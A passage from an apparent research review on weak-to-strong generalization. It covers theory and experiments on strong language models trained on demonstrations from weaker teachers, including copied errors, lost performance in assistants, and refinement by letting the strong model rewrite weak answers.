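Here ε_w² is the teacher's squared error and ε_s² is that of the untrained strong model. Each is the squared distance from the correct rule. The last term is there because the teacher and the strong model are both wrong in ways that don't cancel out. (The proof leaves out a factor of 2 in this term, so the true error is somewhat higher than the limit.)

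For a worked case, give the strong model two concepts. It acts as an ordinary assistant with probability 0.8 and as a correct pirate with probability 0.2. The teacher's rule has length 1 and an overlap of 0.6 with the correct pirate's. The rest of it, with a weight of 0.8, points in a direction that neither of the strong model's rules contains, and represents the teacher's factual errors. The teacher's squared error is (1 − 0.6)² + 0.8² = 0.80, and the strong model's is 0.8² + (1 − 0.2)² = 1.28. With η = 1, the limit is

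0.25 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 1.28 + 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.60

The table shows what the student learns with penalties of different strengths, given unlimited data. A perfect student would have weights of 0, 1 and 0.

| Penalty η | Ordinary assistant | Correct pirate | Teacher's errors | Squared error | Limit from the proposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (copies the teacher) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
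| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| No fine-tuning | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.28 |

The first row repeats the result of the divergence argument, that a student trained without a penalty ends up identical to its teacher. With a penalty of 0.5, the student's error is 0.64, the lowest that plain fine-tuning can reach in this example. Under the proposition, then, a student can still beat its teacher, whose error is 0.80, but it can't reach the ceiling, however much data the developer collects. If the ceiling is an error of zero, this student recovers only 20% of the gap.

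A stronger penalty keeps out more of the teacher's errors, but also more of the persona. Somerstep and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they trained GPT-4o-mini with Llama-2-7B as the teacher. GPT-4o graded the results out of 10 on a short version of TruthfulQA. In one run, they gave each training question two answers, one from the teacher and one from the strong model, which works much like a strong penalty. The student scored 7.92 for content but only 2.38 for style. In another run, they first trained GPT-3.5 on the teacher's answers and then trained GPT-4o-mini on GPT-3.5's answers. The student scored 3.79 for content and 8.42 for style.

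### What the student is able to learn

The model is very simple, and its predictions are pessimistic partly because of how it treats fine-tuning. It assumes that the student can learn the teacher's errors as easily as anything else. It represents the student's own knowledge only through β_s, a single rule that averages the ordinary assistant and the correct pirate.

Somerstep and colleagues compare this with an idealized learner that can only change how much weight it gives to the concepts it already has. In the worked case, this learner can mix the ordinary assistant and the correct pirate in any proportion, but it cannot reproduce the teacher's errors. The mixture closest to the teacher's answers is 20% ordinary assistant and 80% correct pirate. Its squared error is 0.08, compared with 0.64 for the best result of plain fine-tuning. This is roughly the fourth premise, that the student works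 out from the teacher's answers which kind of answer to give and supplies the content itself. To get closer to this ideal, they propose having the strong model rewrite the weak answers before it is trained on them.

Even the idealized learner fails if the strong model already has a concept for pirates who get their facts wrong. That concept would match the teacher's answers exactly, so the learner would give it all the weight and end up with the teacher's error of 0.80. Somerstep and colleagues exclude this case by assumption, and in an appendix they call a version of it "obviously problematic". The assumption is doubtful for a real base model, because the web contains a lot of confident, badly informed writing, and a model that predicts such text well must have some representation of it.

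Similarly, Burns and colleagues worry that future models may easily reproduce the errors of their human supervisors, because training on human text will make them good at predicting what people say. They think their own students may have had less of this problem, because nobody had trained them to predict the answers of weaker models. Today's base models have often been trained on a lot of text from earlier chatbots, so they may be better at imitating one.

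Several other theories predict that plain fine-tuning will help, largely because they limit what the student can learn. As Somerstep and colleagues summarize this work, Charikar and colleagues assume that the student comes from a convex set, one that contains every blend of any two of its members, and calculate how far it will surpass its teacher. The mixtures of the assistant and the correct pirate form such a set, and there the student's gain over its teacher is 0.80 − 0.08 = 0.72. This is exactly the squared distance between the two, which measures how far the student fails to fit its teacher. Lang and colleagues derive gains from how the strong model behaves on groups of neighboring inputs, and Wu and Sahai prove that gains can occur for a particular type of high-dimensional data.

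These theories are compatible with Somerstep and colleagues' result because they describe students for which the teacher's errors are hard to learn, while Somerstep and colleagues describe one for which they are easy. Which kind of student a real model resembles probably depends on the errors and the length of training. A small adjustment may be enough to change the balance between concepts the model already has, while learning a new pattern of mistakes takes a larger one. This would explain why Burns and colleagues' students often improved at first and then got worse.

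Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, predict a similar course. In their theory, pretraining places the student close enough to the correct solution that training on even flawed labels moves it closer. The student then stops improving at a distance from that solution that depends on the teacher. Their upper limit on the final squared error includes the term 2φ²/μ², where φ measures how far the teacher's systematic errors push training in the wrong direction, and μ measures how strongly the correct part of the signal pulls the student toward the correct solution. More data doesn't reduce this term. In their simulations, well-pretrained students quickly beat the teacher and leveled off, but with much longer training they slowly drifted back toward the teacher's level.

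They also tested real models as students, taken from 154 stages of pretraining for Pythia-6.9B and 317 for OLMo-7B. The teachers had about 1 billion parameters, and the task was to judge which replies were more helpful or more harmless. Students from the earliest stages, such as the first 15 or so for Pythia, did not beat their teachers. Later ones did, but their accuracy eventually stopped rising and fluctuated. This fits the idea that the student's advantage comes from pretraining. However, the researchers trained only a final linear layer on top of a frozen model, so the student could not change its inner layers to fit the teacher's errors, as it often can in ordinary instruction tuning.

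In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) prove that a small two-layer network with trainable inner weights can learn a task from a weak specialist and keep what it knew about other tasks. In the same setting, training on correct answers can make the network forget related tasks. The two methods differ in more than the teacher, so the weak teacher alone may not explain this result. The weak-teacher method uses inputs from a distribution meant to represent the strong model's own output, and it transforms the teacher's scores mathematically before training on them. Under the guarantee, the student's error also can't fall below a level that includes the teacher's own error. The theory covers numerical scores, not written answers, and the experiments use only synthetic data.

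### When teacher and student know different things

A student can also learn behavior that made sense for its teacher but doesn't make sense for a model that knows more or less. Leo Gao, a co-author of Burns and colleagues' paper, describes both cases in the Alignment Forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. (Behavior cloning is training a model to imitate demonstrations, so instruction tuning is an example of it.)

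In the first case, the teacher knows more. Imagine demonstrations by a shop assistant who knows which day the shop is closed and always states it plainly. A student that doesn't know the day can still learn to answer plainly. If h is the fact it is missing, the student's probability of giving answer y is

P(y) = Σ P(y | h) P(h)

where P(h) is how likely the student considers each possibility. As Gao points out, sampling from this is the same as guessing h and then answering as if the guess were an observed fact. A student that considers all seven days equally likely will name one with complete confidence and be right one time in seven. The demonstrations were all true, and they taught it to make things up.

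The second case, where the student knows more than the teacher, is the one that matters for weak teachers. The student learns to act as though it knew less, which is the opposite of what a developer wants when using demonstrations to bring out a model's abilities. In Gao's example, a model is better at mental arithmetic than the person it imitates, and there is a small penalty for using a calculator. The model will use the calculator too often because the person needed it. Gao considers this generally less dangerous than making things up, but notes that it may lead people to underestimate what the model knows.

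OpenAI co-founder John Schulman made a similar argument in an April 2023 Berkeley lecture, published as the Berkeley News episode *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. According to The Decoder, he used the example of a training question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film. If the model learned in pretraining that the film is called *Solo*, a demonstration with that answer teaches it to answer correctly. If it didn't, the same demonstration teaches it to answer without knowing. Demonstrations with wrong answers can instead teach the model to withhold what it knows.

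Withholding is easiest to see with a cautious teacher. Suppose the teacher answers 30 of 100 questions and replies "I don't know" to the other 70, while the student knows the answers to 60, including the teacher's 30. If the student can tell which questions the teacher would know, it will learn to answer only those 30. If it can't tell, it will learn to say "I don't know" with a probability of 70% whatever the question. If the developer then removes random slips by setting the temperature so low that the student always chooses its most likely answer, it will say "I don't know" to every question.

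Developers can find and delete such replies, but confident errors are harder to spot and may teach the student something worse. From training on the answer that names John Wayne for Billy the Kid, the student could learn this one false fact. It could also learn to give a famous actor's name regardless of who was in the film. Doing so lowers its loss on many more of the teacher's wrong answers, but raises its loss on the correct ones. The student is more likely to learn this habit if it can predict which questions the teacher will get wrong, for example because they are about less famous films.

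As a remedy, Schulman recommends including demonstrations that express uncertainty, question a false premise or admit a mistake, and then using reinforcement learning to teach the model when to do each. This works best if the model can tell what it knows, which Schulman thinks it often can for simple questions. But someone has to reward correct answers during reinforcement learning, and a weak teacher is poor at identifying them.

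In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues tested how training on unfamiliar facts affects a model. According to the post *Does Fine-Tuning cause more Hallucinations*, the model's tendency to make things up increased linearly with the number of demonstrations with new facts that it had learned. Demonstrations of facts it already knew helped it use its existing knowledge. The researchers recommend stopping training early and filtering out the unfamiliar facts.

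A weak teacher's correct answers mostly contain facts that a strong student already learned in pretraining. Its errors are more like unfamiliar facts, since the student's pretraining gives them little support. A developer could therefore try dropping the answers to which the base model assigns the lowest probability. But the base model would also assign a low probability to "Ahoy" as the start of an answer about a Western, so this simple filter could remove the persona along with the error about John Wayne.

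## Experiments with strong students and weak teachers

The most direct test of the argument for weak teachers is to have a weak model write demonstrations, train a strong base model on them, and compare the trained model with the same base model given a good prompt. OpenAI's team came close to this test in its original weak-to-strong experiments but left training on replies written only by weaker models to future work.

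Several groups have since trained strong students on answers written by weaker models. Some students gained up to 15 points on reasoning tests, while others lost about half their score on a test of chat answers. Students tended to improve if they had an ability that earlier training had not brought out, and to get worse if their developers had already tuned them as assistants.

### Students with ability left to unlock

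The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes how NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter base model with a weaker teacher. In the first round, the model learned from dialogues and preference data generated with Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, a much smaller chatbot. NVIDIA chose Mixtral because it was a good model with a permissive license, so developers may have legal reasons to use a weaker teacher even when better ones exist. The new assistant outperformed Mixtral, and NVIDIA used it to generate the data for the second round.

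NVIDIA attributes the result to its base model already being better than Mixtral, which fits the argument for weak teachers. But the student also learned from preference data, so the demonstrations may not account for the whole result. Outperforming the teacher is also a fairly easy test, which a strong base model might pass with a good prompt alone.

In *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024) tested whether a student's writing would be less toxic than its teacher's. They used GPT-1 and GPT-2 models, which are tiny by current standards. The teacher learned to continue sentences by training on examples of inoffensive text, and the student then trained on the teacher's continuations. On an automatic toxicity scale from 0 to 1, the teacher's continuations averaged 0.259 and the student's 0.222, compared with 0.200 for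 a strong model trained on the original examples. The paper reports that the student recovered 37% of the gap between the teacher and the strong model, but its own formula gives 63%, and 37% is the share not recovered. The student clearly improved on its teacher, but avoiding offensive language depends more on style than on knowledge, and the comparison leaves out the student's toxicity before training.

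Students have also outperformed their teachers on tasks that take many steps, such as shopping on a simulated website or doing experiments in a text-based game. In one pairing from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025), the student was Llama-3 8B and the teacher was Llama-2 13B, so the stronger model was smaller but from a newer generation. In the text-based game, a student trained on sets of six attempts by its teacher beat the model used as the ceiling for student performance. That ceiling was probably too low, perhaps because the model's training examples covered fewer situations than the sets of six attempts.

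A student can outperform its teacher and still leave much of its own ability unused. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained students whose full ability they had already measured. Students trained on Llama-7B's demonstrations outperformed Llama-7B, but often fell far short of their full ability.

### Reasoning taught by much smaller models

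The most informative results come from *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, which covers several students and teachers and gives each student's score before training. The students were Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the smallest was a version pretrained on extra mathematics. The teachers were smaller Qwen2.5 models that had learned through reinforcement learning to write long, careful solutions. Each teacher wrote one solution to every problem in a set of harder competition problems, and the researchers trained the students on these solutions for five passes. They averaged each model's scores on four mathematics tests and GPQA, a graduate-level science test.

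The teacher with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 30.9%. Training on this teacher's solutions raised the 14-billion-parameter student's average from 35.9% to 42.6% and the 32-billion-parameter student's from 38.9% to 45.4%. Both students outscored the teacher before training, and the researchers had not removed the teacher's wrong solutions. This is probably the clearest evidence so far that a strong base model can gain from a weaker model's demonstrations.

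The weak solutions still brought out only part of what the students could do. The same two students averaged 54.7% and 59.6% after reinforcement learning, and training on the weak solutions closed about a third of the gap between their untrained scores and these. After training on LIMO, a set of high-quality solutions, the students averaged 45.9% and 49.6%. The weak solutions closed 67% and 61% of the gap to these scores, though this comparison is rough because LIMO contains different problems.

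The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure, close to 94% of the gains from reinforcement learning. That is for the 7-billion-parameter student on one test, after the researchers used an answer key to remove every solution with a wrong final answer. Without this filter, the figure is 58%. Filtering raised the students' averages by 1 to 10 points and helped most with the weakest teacher. It also adds supervision, because someone has to know the right answers. *Allspark* (2026) notes that earlier work on reasoning by Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) also trained a student on selected solutions from a weaker model, though a developer can select solutions without an answer key.

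With the weakest teacher, which had half a billion parameters, the 7-billion-parameter student's average score hardly changed, going from 30.7% to 31.8%, because the student improved on some benchmarks and got worse on others. Its scores in competition mathematics fell from 60.2% to 52.0% on MATH-500 and from 25.6% to 16.3% on a set of olympiad problems. Its scores rose from 14.1% to 28.8% on GPQA and from 13.6% to 26.8% on Minerva, a set of university-level questions in mathematics and science. The teacher scored only 9.9% on Minerva.

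The rise on GPQA is less impressive than it looks. The questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, and a model that scores 14.1% must often have failed to give an answer the scoring program could read. The student probably learned to present its answers properly while copying some of the teacher's poor reasoning. The prompt may also have lowered its untrained score, since Liu and colleagues had found that the same base model's scores depended heavily on the prompt. A better prompt might therefore have achieved part of what training did.

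This is less of a problem for the two larger students. Their GPQA scores started above chance and barely changed after training on the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher's answers, while their scores rose on all four mathematics tests. They seem to have learned a better way of working through problems rather than new scientific knowledge.

How a teacher solved problems mattered more than how often it was right. The researchers also used the 32-billion-parameter base model, which had no reinforcement learning, as a teacher. It solved 60.4% of MATH-500, close to the small reasoning teacher's 59.0%. Yet the 7-billion-parameter student reached 67.2% after learning from the large base model and 71.2% after learning from the small reasoning model. On AMC, a 40-question competition, the large teacher's solutions left the student at 40%, while the small teacher's raised it to 52.5%.

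Even solutions with wrong answers were useful. The same student averaged 45.6% after training on all the small reasoning teacher's solutions and 43.8% after training only on the wrong ones. In one example, a teacher set out its work properly but made a numerical error, and the trained student used the same structure with the right numbers. The untrained model also got this problem wrong, and its solution was 307 tokens long, compared with 984 for the trained student's. This illustrates the fourth premise, but it is only one example, chosen by the researchers.

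These teachers, however, had been trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, possibly on some of the same problems. Answer keys therefore influenced the demonstrations even when they weren't used to filter them. The larger teachers were also weaker than the students only in size, since they scored much higher than the students did before training. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning teacher averaged 50.5%, while the 14-billion-parameter student rose from 35.9% to 49.9% after training on all the teacher's solutions.

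### Students that were already assistants

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on answers from weaker models. They removed from UltraFeedback, a public collection of chatbot answers, every answer by a model that ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in a public vote on chatbots. They then trained both models on the better of two remaining answers to each request.

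Both students got worse. The larger one's average on eight benchmarks fell from 63.9 to 56.1, and the smaller one's from 57.8 to 54.0. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares chat answers, the larger student fell from 24.9 to 8.9. Answer style could explain much of that drop, but not the whole decline, because the larger student's average on the other seven benchmarks also fell, from about 69 to 63. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 71.8 to 65.7.

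A control experiment suggests that most of the loss came from the weak answers rather than from further training itself. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own answers to 50,000 requests. Its average fell by 1.2 points, compared with 7.8 after training on the weaker models' answers. The two runs used different requests, so the difference between them is only a rough estimate of the harm from the weak answers.

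In a much simpler experiment, Geng and colleagues looked only at the use of bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote an average of 5.9 per answer. After training on answers with three headings it wrote 4.4, and after training on answers with two it wrote 2.9. Training on answers with nine headings raised its average to 24.6. The student's average rose or fell depending on whether the demonstrations had more or fewer headings than it normally wrote. It didn't just learn that headings are useful and then decide for itself how many to include.

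*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) paired each student with a single teacher, which makes it easier to see how closely the student followed it. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a length-corrected score of 32.3% on AlpacaEval 2. Training on answers from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which scored 13.8%, lowered this to 17.8%. The student outperformed its teacher by 4 points, which weak-to-strong research usually counts as a success, but it also lost 14.5 points, almost half its original score. It recovered only 22% of the gap between the teacher's score and its own original score.

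Llama-3-8B-Instruct did even worse, falling from 28.1% to 13.7% after training on answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which scored 20.2%. Adding the confidence term from OpenAI's experiments raised the two students' scores only a little, to 21.2% and 16.7%.

The researchers then improved both teachers with preference training and repeated the experiment. The Qwen teacher rose to 29.4% and its student ended at 33.0%. The Llama teacher rose to 31.4% and its student ended at 28.7%. The teachers were no longer clearly weaker than their students. The Llama teacher now scored higher than its student had at the start. The Qwen teacher still scored lower on this measure, but it led by 37.8 to 35.2 on the average of four scores from AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Both students ended within a point of where they had started, so the earlier losses disappeared, but demonstrations from a teacher of similar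 quality added almost nothing.

Weak demonstrations did less damage on tests with checkable answers, where the students lost about 5% to 7% of their original scores, compared with about half on AlpacaEval 2. The Qwen student's score fell from 71.8% to 67.6% on MMLU and from 80.4% to 75.3% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The Llama student's score fell from 63.8% to 59.1% on MMLU and from 75.3% to 71.1% on GSM8K. According to the argument for weak teachers, a student takes its presentation from the teacher and keeps its own knowledge. These students did keep most of their knowledge, but their presentation had been better than the teacher's to begin with.

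In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar control experiment on models that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Their students were Qwen3-8B and Tülu3-8B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1. The teacher, Qwen3-4B, answered 8,000 questions that each required several facts. The researchers removed badly formatted answers but not wrong ones, which left 7,638. They scored the students on seven question sets by how well the words of their answers matched reference answers. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 50.7 to 48.5, and Tülu3-8B's fell from 48.7 to 43.8.

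The training was light, with a single pass that changed only an adapter. Both students still got worse on MuSiQue, one of the seven sets, even though the training questions came from its training portion. Tülu3-8B's score fell from 25.6 to 19.7, below the teacher's 23.6. Tülu3-8B may have lost more than Qwen3-8B because it comes from a different model family from the teacher, which made the teacher's answers less like its own.

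But both Geng and colleagues and Sun and colleagues improved their students with the same weak answers by pairing them with even weaker ones and training on the difference. Partly for this reason, recent methods often try to pass on the change that training made to a weak model instead of all of its behavior, as *Allspark* describes.

### Why base models gained and assistants lost

The table covers the experiments that give a student's score both before and after training on a weaker model's answers. The researchers didn't filter any of these answers for correctness.

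| Student | Starting state | Teacher | Test | Before | After | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Base model | Qwen2.5-0.5B, reasoning | Five reasoning tests | 30.7 | 31.8 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Base model | Qwen2.5-1.5B, reasoning | Five reasoning tests | 30.7 | 45.6 | 30.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Base model | Qwen2.5-1.5B, reasoning | Five reasoning tests | 35.9 | 42.6 | 30.9 |
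| Qwen2.5-32B | Base model | Qwen2.5-1.5B, reasoning | Five reasoning tests | 38.9 | 45.4 | 30.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Assistant | Various weaker chatbots | Eight benchmarks | 57.8 | 54.0 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Assistant | Various weaker chatbots | Eight benchmarks | 63.9 | 56.1 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Assistant | Various weaker chatbots | AlpacaEval 2 | 24.9 | 8.9 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Assistant | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 32.3 | 17.8 | 13.8 |
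| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Assistant | The same, improved | AlpacaEval 2 | 32.3 | 33.0 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Assistant | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 28.1 | 13.7 | 20.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Assistant | The same, improved | AlpacaEval 2 | 28.1 | 28.7 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Assistant | Qwen3-4B | Search questions | 50.7 | 48.5 | 44.2* |
| Tülu3-8B | Assistant | Qwen3-4B | Search questions | 48.7 | 43.8 | 44.2* |

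(*Average on four of the seven sets of questions. On those four, Qwen3-8B started at 50.6, and Tülu3-8B fell from 48.0 to 42.8.)

The student's starting state best explains this pattern. A base model loses points because it runs on, skips its working or gives no readable answer, and even a mediocre teacher can correct that. A finished assistant rarely makes these mistakes, so it has little to gain from a weaker model's ordinary answers, but it can still pick up that model's faults.

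However, whether a student is a base model or an assistant is only a rough guide to how much it can gain. Lippmann and Yang's students were already instruction-tuned, but they still improved when trained on solutions GPT-4o wrote in the style of a reasoning model, even when those solutions ended in wrong answers. The solutions demonstrated checking one's work, which the students could do but didn't do enough. The gain probably depends on whether the demonstrations contain something useful that the student can do but doesn't do by default. For a base model that includes most of what an assistant does, while for a finished assistant it may be one or two habits.

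The gap between student and teacher seems to matter less than the quality of the solutions. In the AlpacaEval experiments, the Qwen student started 18.5 points above its original teacher and the Llama student only 7.9 points above, yet they lost almost the same amount, 14.5 and 14.4 points. In the reasoning experiments, the 32-billion-parameter student gained 6.5 points from a teacher 8.1 points below it, while the 7-billion-parameter student gained 1.1 points from a teacher 9.5 points below it. The gap may still have some effect, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost about twice as much as a smaller model from its family when trained on the same answers.

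The amount of training probably affects how far a student moves toward its teacher, but it doesn't explain why some students improved and others got worse. The reasoning students improved after training on their teachers' solutions five times, while the search students got worse after seeing fewer than 8,000 examples once, the opposite of what we'd expect if more exposure always did more harm. A student might still improve on the first thousand demonstrations and decline after the next ten thousand, as OpenAI's students sometimes did when trained on preference labels.

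The type of test affects the size of the losses and may exaggerate the difference between the two groups. The largest losses were on AlpacaEval 2, which rewards style, and no base model in the table was tested on it. A base model might well improve on that test after learning from a mediocre chatbot. In Hewitt and colleagues' experiments, the untuned base models lost almost every comparison with their tuned versions, so even clumsy answers would have been an improvement. All the base models in the table learned mathematics, where a long and careful solution helps a student find the right answer. If they had learned from a weak chatbot's ordinary answers about history or medicine, they might have gained in style and lost in accuracy.

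The assistants' lower scores also have at least two possible causes. A student may copy its teacher's mistakes, because training on the teacher's answers reinforces them. The teacher's unfamiliar way of writing may also disrupt behavior that worked. Copying alone can't easily explain the scores of the Llama student on AlpacaEval 2 or Tülu3-8B on search questions, because both ended below their teachers, and a perfect copy would have matched them. Either cause could explain the lower scores of the Qwen students, which stayed above their teachers.

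### Comparisons that are still missing

None of these studies trained the base and assistant versions of the same model on the same weak answers, which would be the simplest way to test whether the starting state explains the difference. The experiments on base models also differed from those on assistants in almost everything else, including the subject, the teacher's training and the test.

The experiment that OpenAI's team left to future work also remains largely undone for general instruction tuning. NVIDIA came closest, but it also trained on preference data, and it compared its student with the teacher. A better test would train a base model on demonstrations covering many subjects, all written by one ordinary chatbot that is clearly weaker than the base model is with a good prompt. As a ceiling, it would train the same base model on high-quality answers to the same requests. It would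 measure both how much people like the student's answers and how often those answers are right. The reasoning study had an untrained baseline and two possible ceilings, but its teachers had already learned from an answer key, and its baseline may have been too low.

Researchers need to test the effect of the number of demonstrations separately. If 500 weak answers are enough to teach a base model how to respond, a developer could stop there and avoid training it on the errors in the next 50,000. To find out, researchers would have to save the student at many points during training and test each version on questions the teacher gets wrong.

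Comparing the student's wrong answers with the teacher's on each question would also help to distinguish copied mistakes from general disruption. OpenAI's team did this for labels, but the studies of written answers mostly compare average scores. Developers need to know the cause because the remedies differ. Removing the teacher's wrong answers should reduce copying, but it would do little for a student disrupted by an unfamiliar style. That student would need demonstrations closer to what it would have written itself.

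## Letting the strong model rewrite the weak answers

The simplest way to get demonstrations close to what the strong model would write is to have it write them. A method called refinement does this by putting the weak answers in the strong model's prompt as examples. The strong model infers from them what kind of answer the developer wants and answers the training questions itself. The developer then trains it on these new answers instead of the weak ones. Somerstep and colleagues proposed refinement alongside their explanation of why plain fine-tuning copies a weak teacher's mistakes, and Yang, Ma and Liu developed a similar method at about the same time.

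### How refinement works

The developer starts with a set of questions and the weak teacher's answers to them, and then:

1. picks a few of the questions with their weak answers as examples;
2. puts the examples in the strong model's prompt, followed by one of the remaining questions without its weak answer;
3. keeps the strong model's answer, and repeats this for every remaining question;
4. trains the strong model on the questions and its own new answers, with no examples in the prompt.

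For their pirate experiment, Somerstep and colleagues used 100 questions from Dolly, a public collection of instructions, and put five examples in each prompt. One question was about Billy the Kid, and Falcon-7B had answered it with John Wayne. GPT-3.5 received this question after several others with pirate answers. Its answer greeted "hearties", as Falcon-7B's had, but named the right actor, Paul Newman. It also included a wink, a kind of stage direction that weak models often included in their pirate answers.

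GPT-3.5 received a pirate's answers to questions on other subjects, not the answer that named John Wayne. A false answer about an airline doesn't make a false answer about a film more likely, unless the model infers that being wrong is part of the role.

A student that perfectly fit the refined answers would respond without examples in its prompt the way it already responded with them, rather than copying its teacher.

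### Why flawed examples can be enough

In Somerstep and colleagues' mathematical model, the examples change how much weight the strong model gives to each of its concepts:

weight of concept k ∝ α_k × P(the weak answers in the prompt | concept k)

Suppose the strong model starts with odds of 4:1 in favor of the ordinary assistant, and a pirate is ten times as likely as the assistant to write each example. After one example the odds are 10:4 in favor of the pirate, and after five they are 25,000:1. The examples can be incorrect, as long as they are more likely under the right concept than under any other.

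The theorem on refined answers puts an upper limit on the trained student's expected squared error, up to a constant factor:

error ≲ dσ²/n + Σ (α_k / α_k\*) e^(−mρ)

The sum runs over all the wrong concepts. Here n is the number of refined answers, m is the number of examples in the prompt, d is how many numbers make up a question, and σ² is the amount of noise in the strong model's answers. The first term is ordinary statistical error, which shrinks as the developer collects more refined answers. The second comes from the chance that the strong model picks the wrong concept, and it falls exponentially with the number of examples. The teacher's mistakes matter only through ρ. For a teacher with systematic errors,

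ρ = (β_k\* · β_w)² / 36σ²

where β_k\* · β_w is the overlap between the teacher's rule and the correct one. If the overlap is half as large, the prompt needs four times as many examples to have the same effect. Plain fine-tuning has an error that no amount of data removes, but here both terms go to zero as the developer adds refined answers and examples.

This result depends on strong assumptions. The strong model must already contain the correct concept, and the teacher's rule must not overlap with any of the wrong ones. The strong model must also treat each example as independent evidence, which Somerstep and colleagues concede is a strong assumption. They prove a related result without independence, but that version has to rule out weak answers that look like a different concept. The theorem therefore assumes that the strong model can do the task and that the examples point to it, which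 is much of what anyone arguing for weak teachers needs to establish. It shows that, under these assumptions, the teacher's errors do little lasting harm.

### Pirates, word problems and analogies

The researchers tested refinement on GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, which were both already assistants. For the pirate task, they used four weak teachers, and GPT-4o graded the trained models' answers out of 10 for content and for style. Plain fine-tuning on the weak answers lowered content scores well below the original model's, and worse teachers lowered them further. With refinement, content scores stayed close to the original model's or exceeded them.

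The table gives GPT-4o-mini's scores on a short version of TruthfulQA. It compares refinement with the two-stage training that passes the weak answers through GPT-3.5 first.

| Weak teacher | Refinement, content | Refinement, style | Two stages, content | Two stages, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 7.58 | 5.70 | 2.88 | 4.49 |
| Gemma 2B | 7.07 | 7.70 | 5.29 | 8.47 |
| Llama-2-7B | 7.33 | 7.99 | 3.79 | 8.42 |
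| Mistral-7B | 7.07 | 7.85 | 3.12 | 7.87 |

With refinement, the choice of teacher hardly affected content but did affect style. Falcon's students imitated a pirate least convincingly under both methods. The strong model can correct a teacher's factual errors from its own knowledge, but it can learn what the developer wants only from the examples. The persona also carried over less well to everyday requests with refinement than with two-stage training. On a short version of AlpacaEval, refinement's style scores ranged from 4.10 to 6.71, while two-stage training scored between 7.30 and 8.65 with every teacher except Falcon.

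In the mathematics experiment, the teachers were Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and a small Gemma model, all first trained on correct solutions. Refinement used three weak solutions per prompt for GSM8K and two for MATH, a set of competition problems. Plain fine-tuning did not improve GPT-3.5 on either set with any teacher, and often made it substantially worse. Refinement improved it. For GPT-4o-mini, refinement worked better than plain fine-tuning but improved little on the original model. Perhaps GPT-4o-mini already wrote out its solutions well, so it had less to learn from the examples.

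The explanation experiment asked the strong models to explain scientific ideas through analogies, with results similar to those for the pirate task. The researchers also tried a variant called infer-and-respond, in which the strong model first reads some weak answers and describes their style in a sentence, then answers the questions with only that description in its prompt. In one case, Llama-2-7B had compared the principle of least action in physics to a river that minimizes its energy as it flows downhill, which explains very little. GPT described the style as "friendly and engaging", with relatable examples and metaphors, and then compared the principle to finding the quickest route across a crowded city. This variant improved style scores. It should also keep out more of the teacher's errors, because the weak answers are not in the prompt when the strong model writes its own.

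All these comparisons lack a prompted baseline. Somerstep and colleagues reasonably argue that a student should have to beat the untrained strong model as well as its teacher. But they tested the untrained model without any examples, even though the same model had written the training data with five weak answers in its prompt. Prompted the same way, it could presumably have answered the test questions about as well as the trained student. If so, refinement mostly makes the effect of a good prompt permanent. That is useful because the developer no longer has to include the examples in every request, but it doesn't show that training brought out anything prompting could not.

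### When mistakes look like part of the task

Min and colleagues' results with random labels suggest that refinement should work well when errors are scattered. But a strong model given five answers with the same kind of mistake may reasonably treat that mistake as an instruction to follow.

Somerstep and colleagues ran into this problem when trying to teach GPT models to write about women in male-dominated jobs. They had a model insert factual errors into short biographies of famous women. One version turned the astronomer Vera Rubin into a French botanist with a Nobel Prize in Literature. Another described Judith Love Cohen, an aerospace engineer, as one of the "least recognized" marine biologists of her era. When the researchers asked the strong model to infer the values behind such texts, it picked up toxic ones, because the texts misrepresented what the women had achieved.

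They switched to a method with no inference, in which the strong model is given one weak answer at a time and asked to improve it. On a 10-point scale, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 8.76 before training, 6.81 after training on the false biographies and 8.77 after training on the improved ones. But this method shows the strong model the false answer to the same question, and the model may not correct all of it. The improved biography made Cohen an aerospace engineer again but still credited her with saving the crew of a ship called *Arctic Explorer 13*, a fabrication from the corrupted version.

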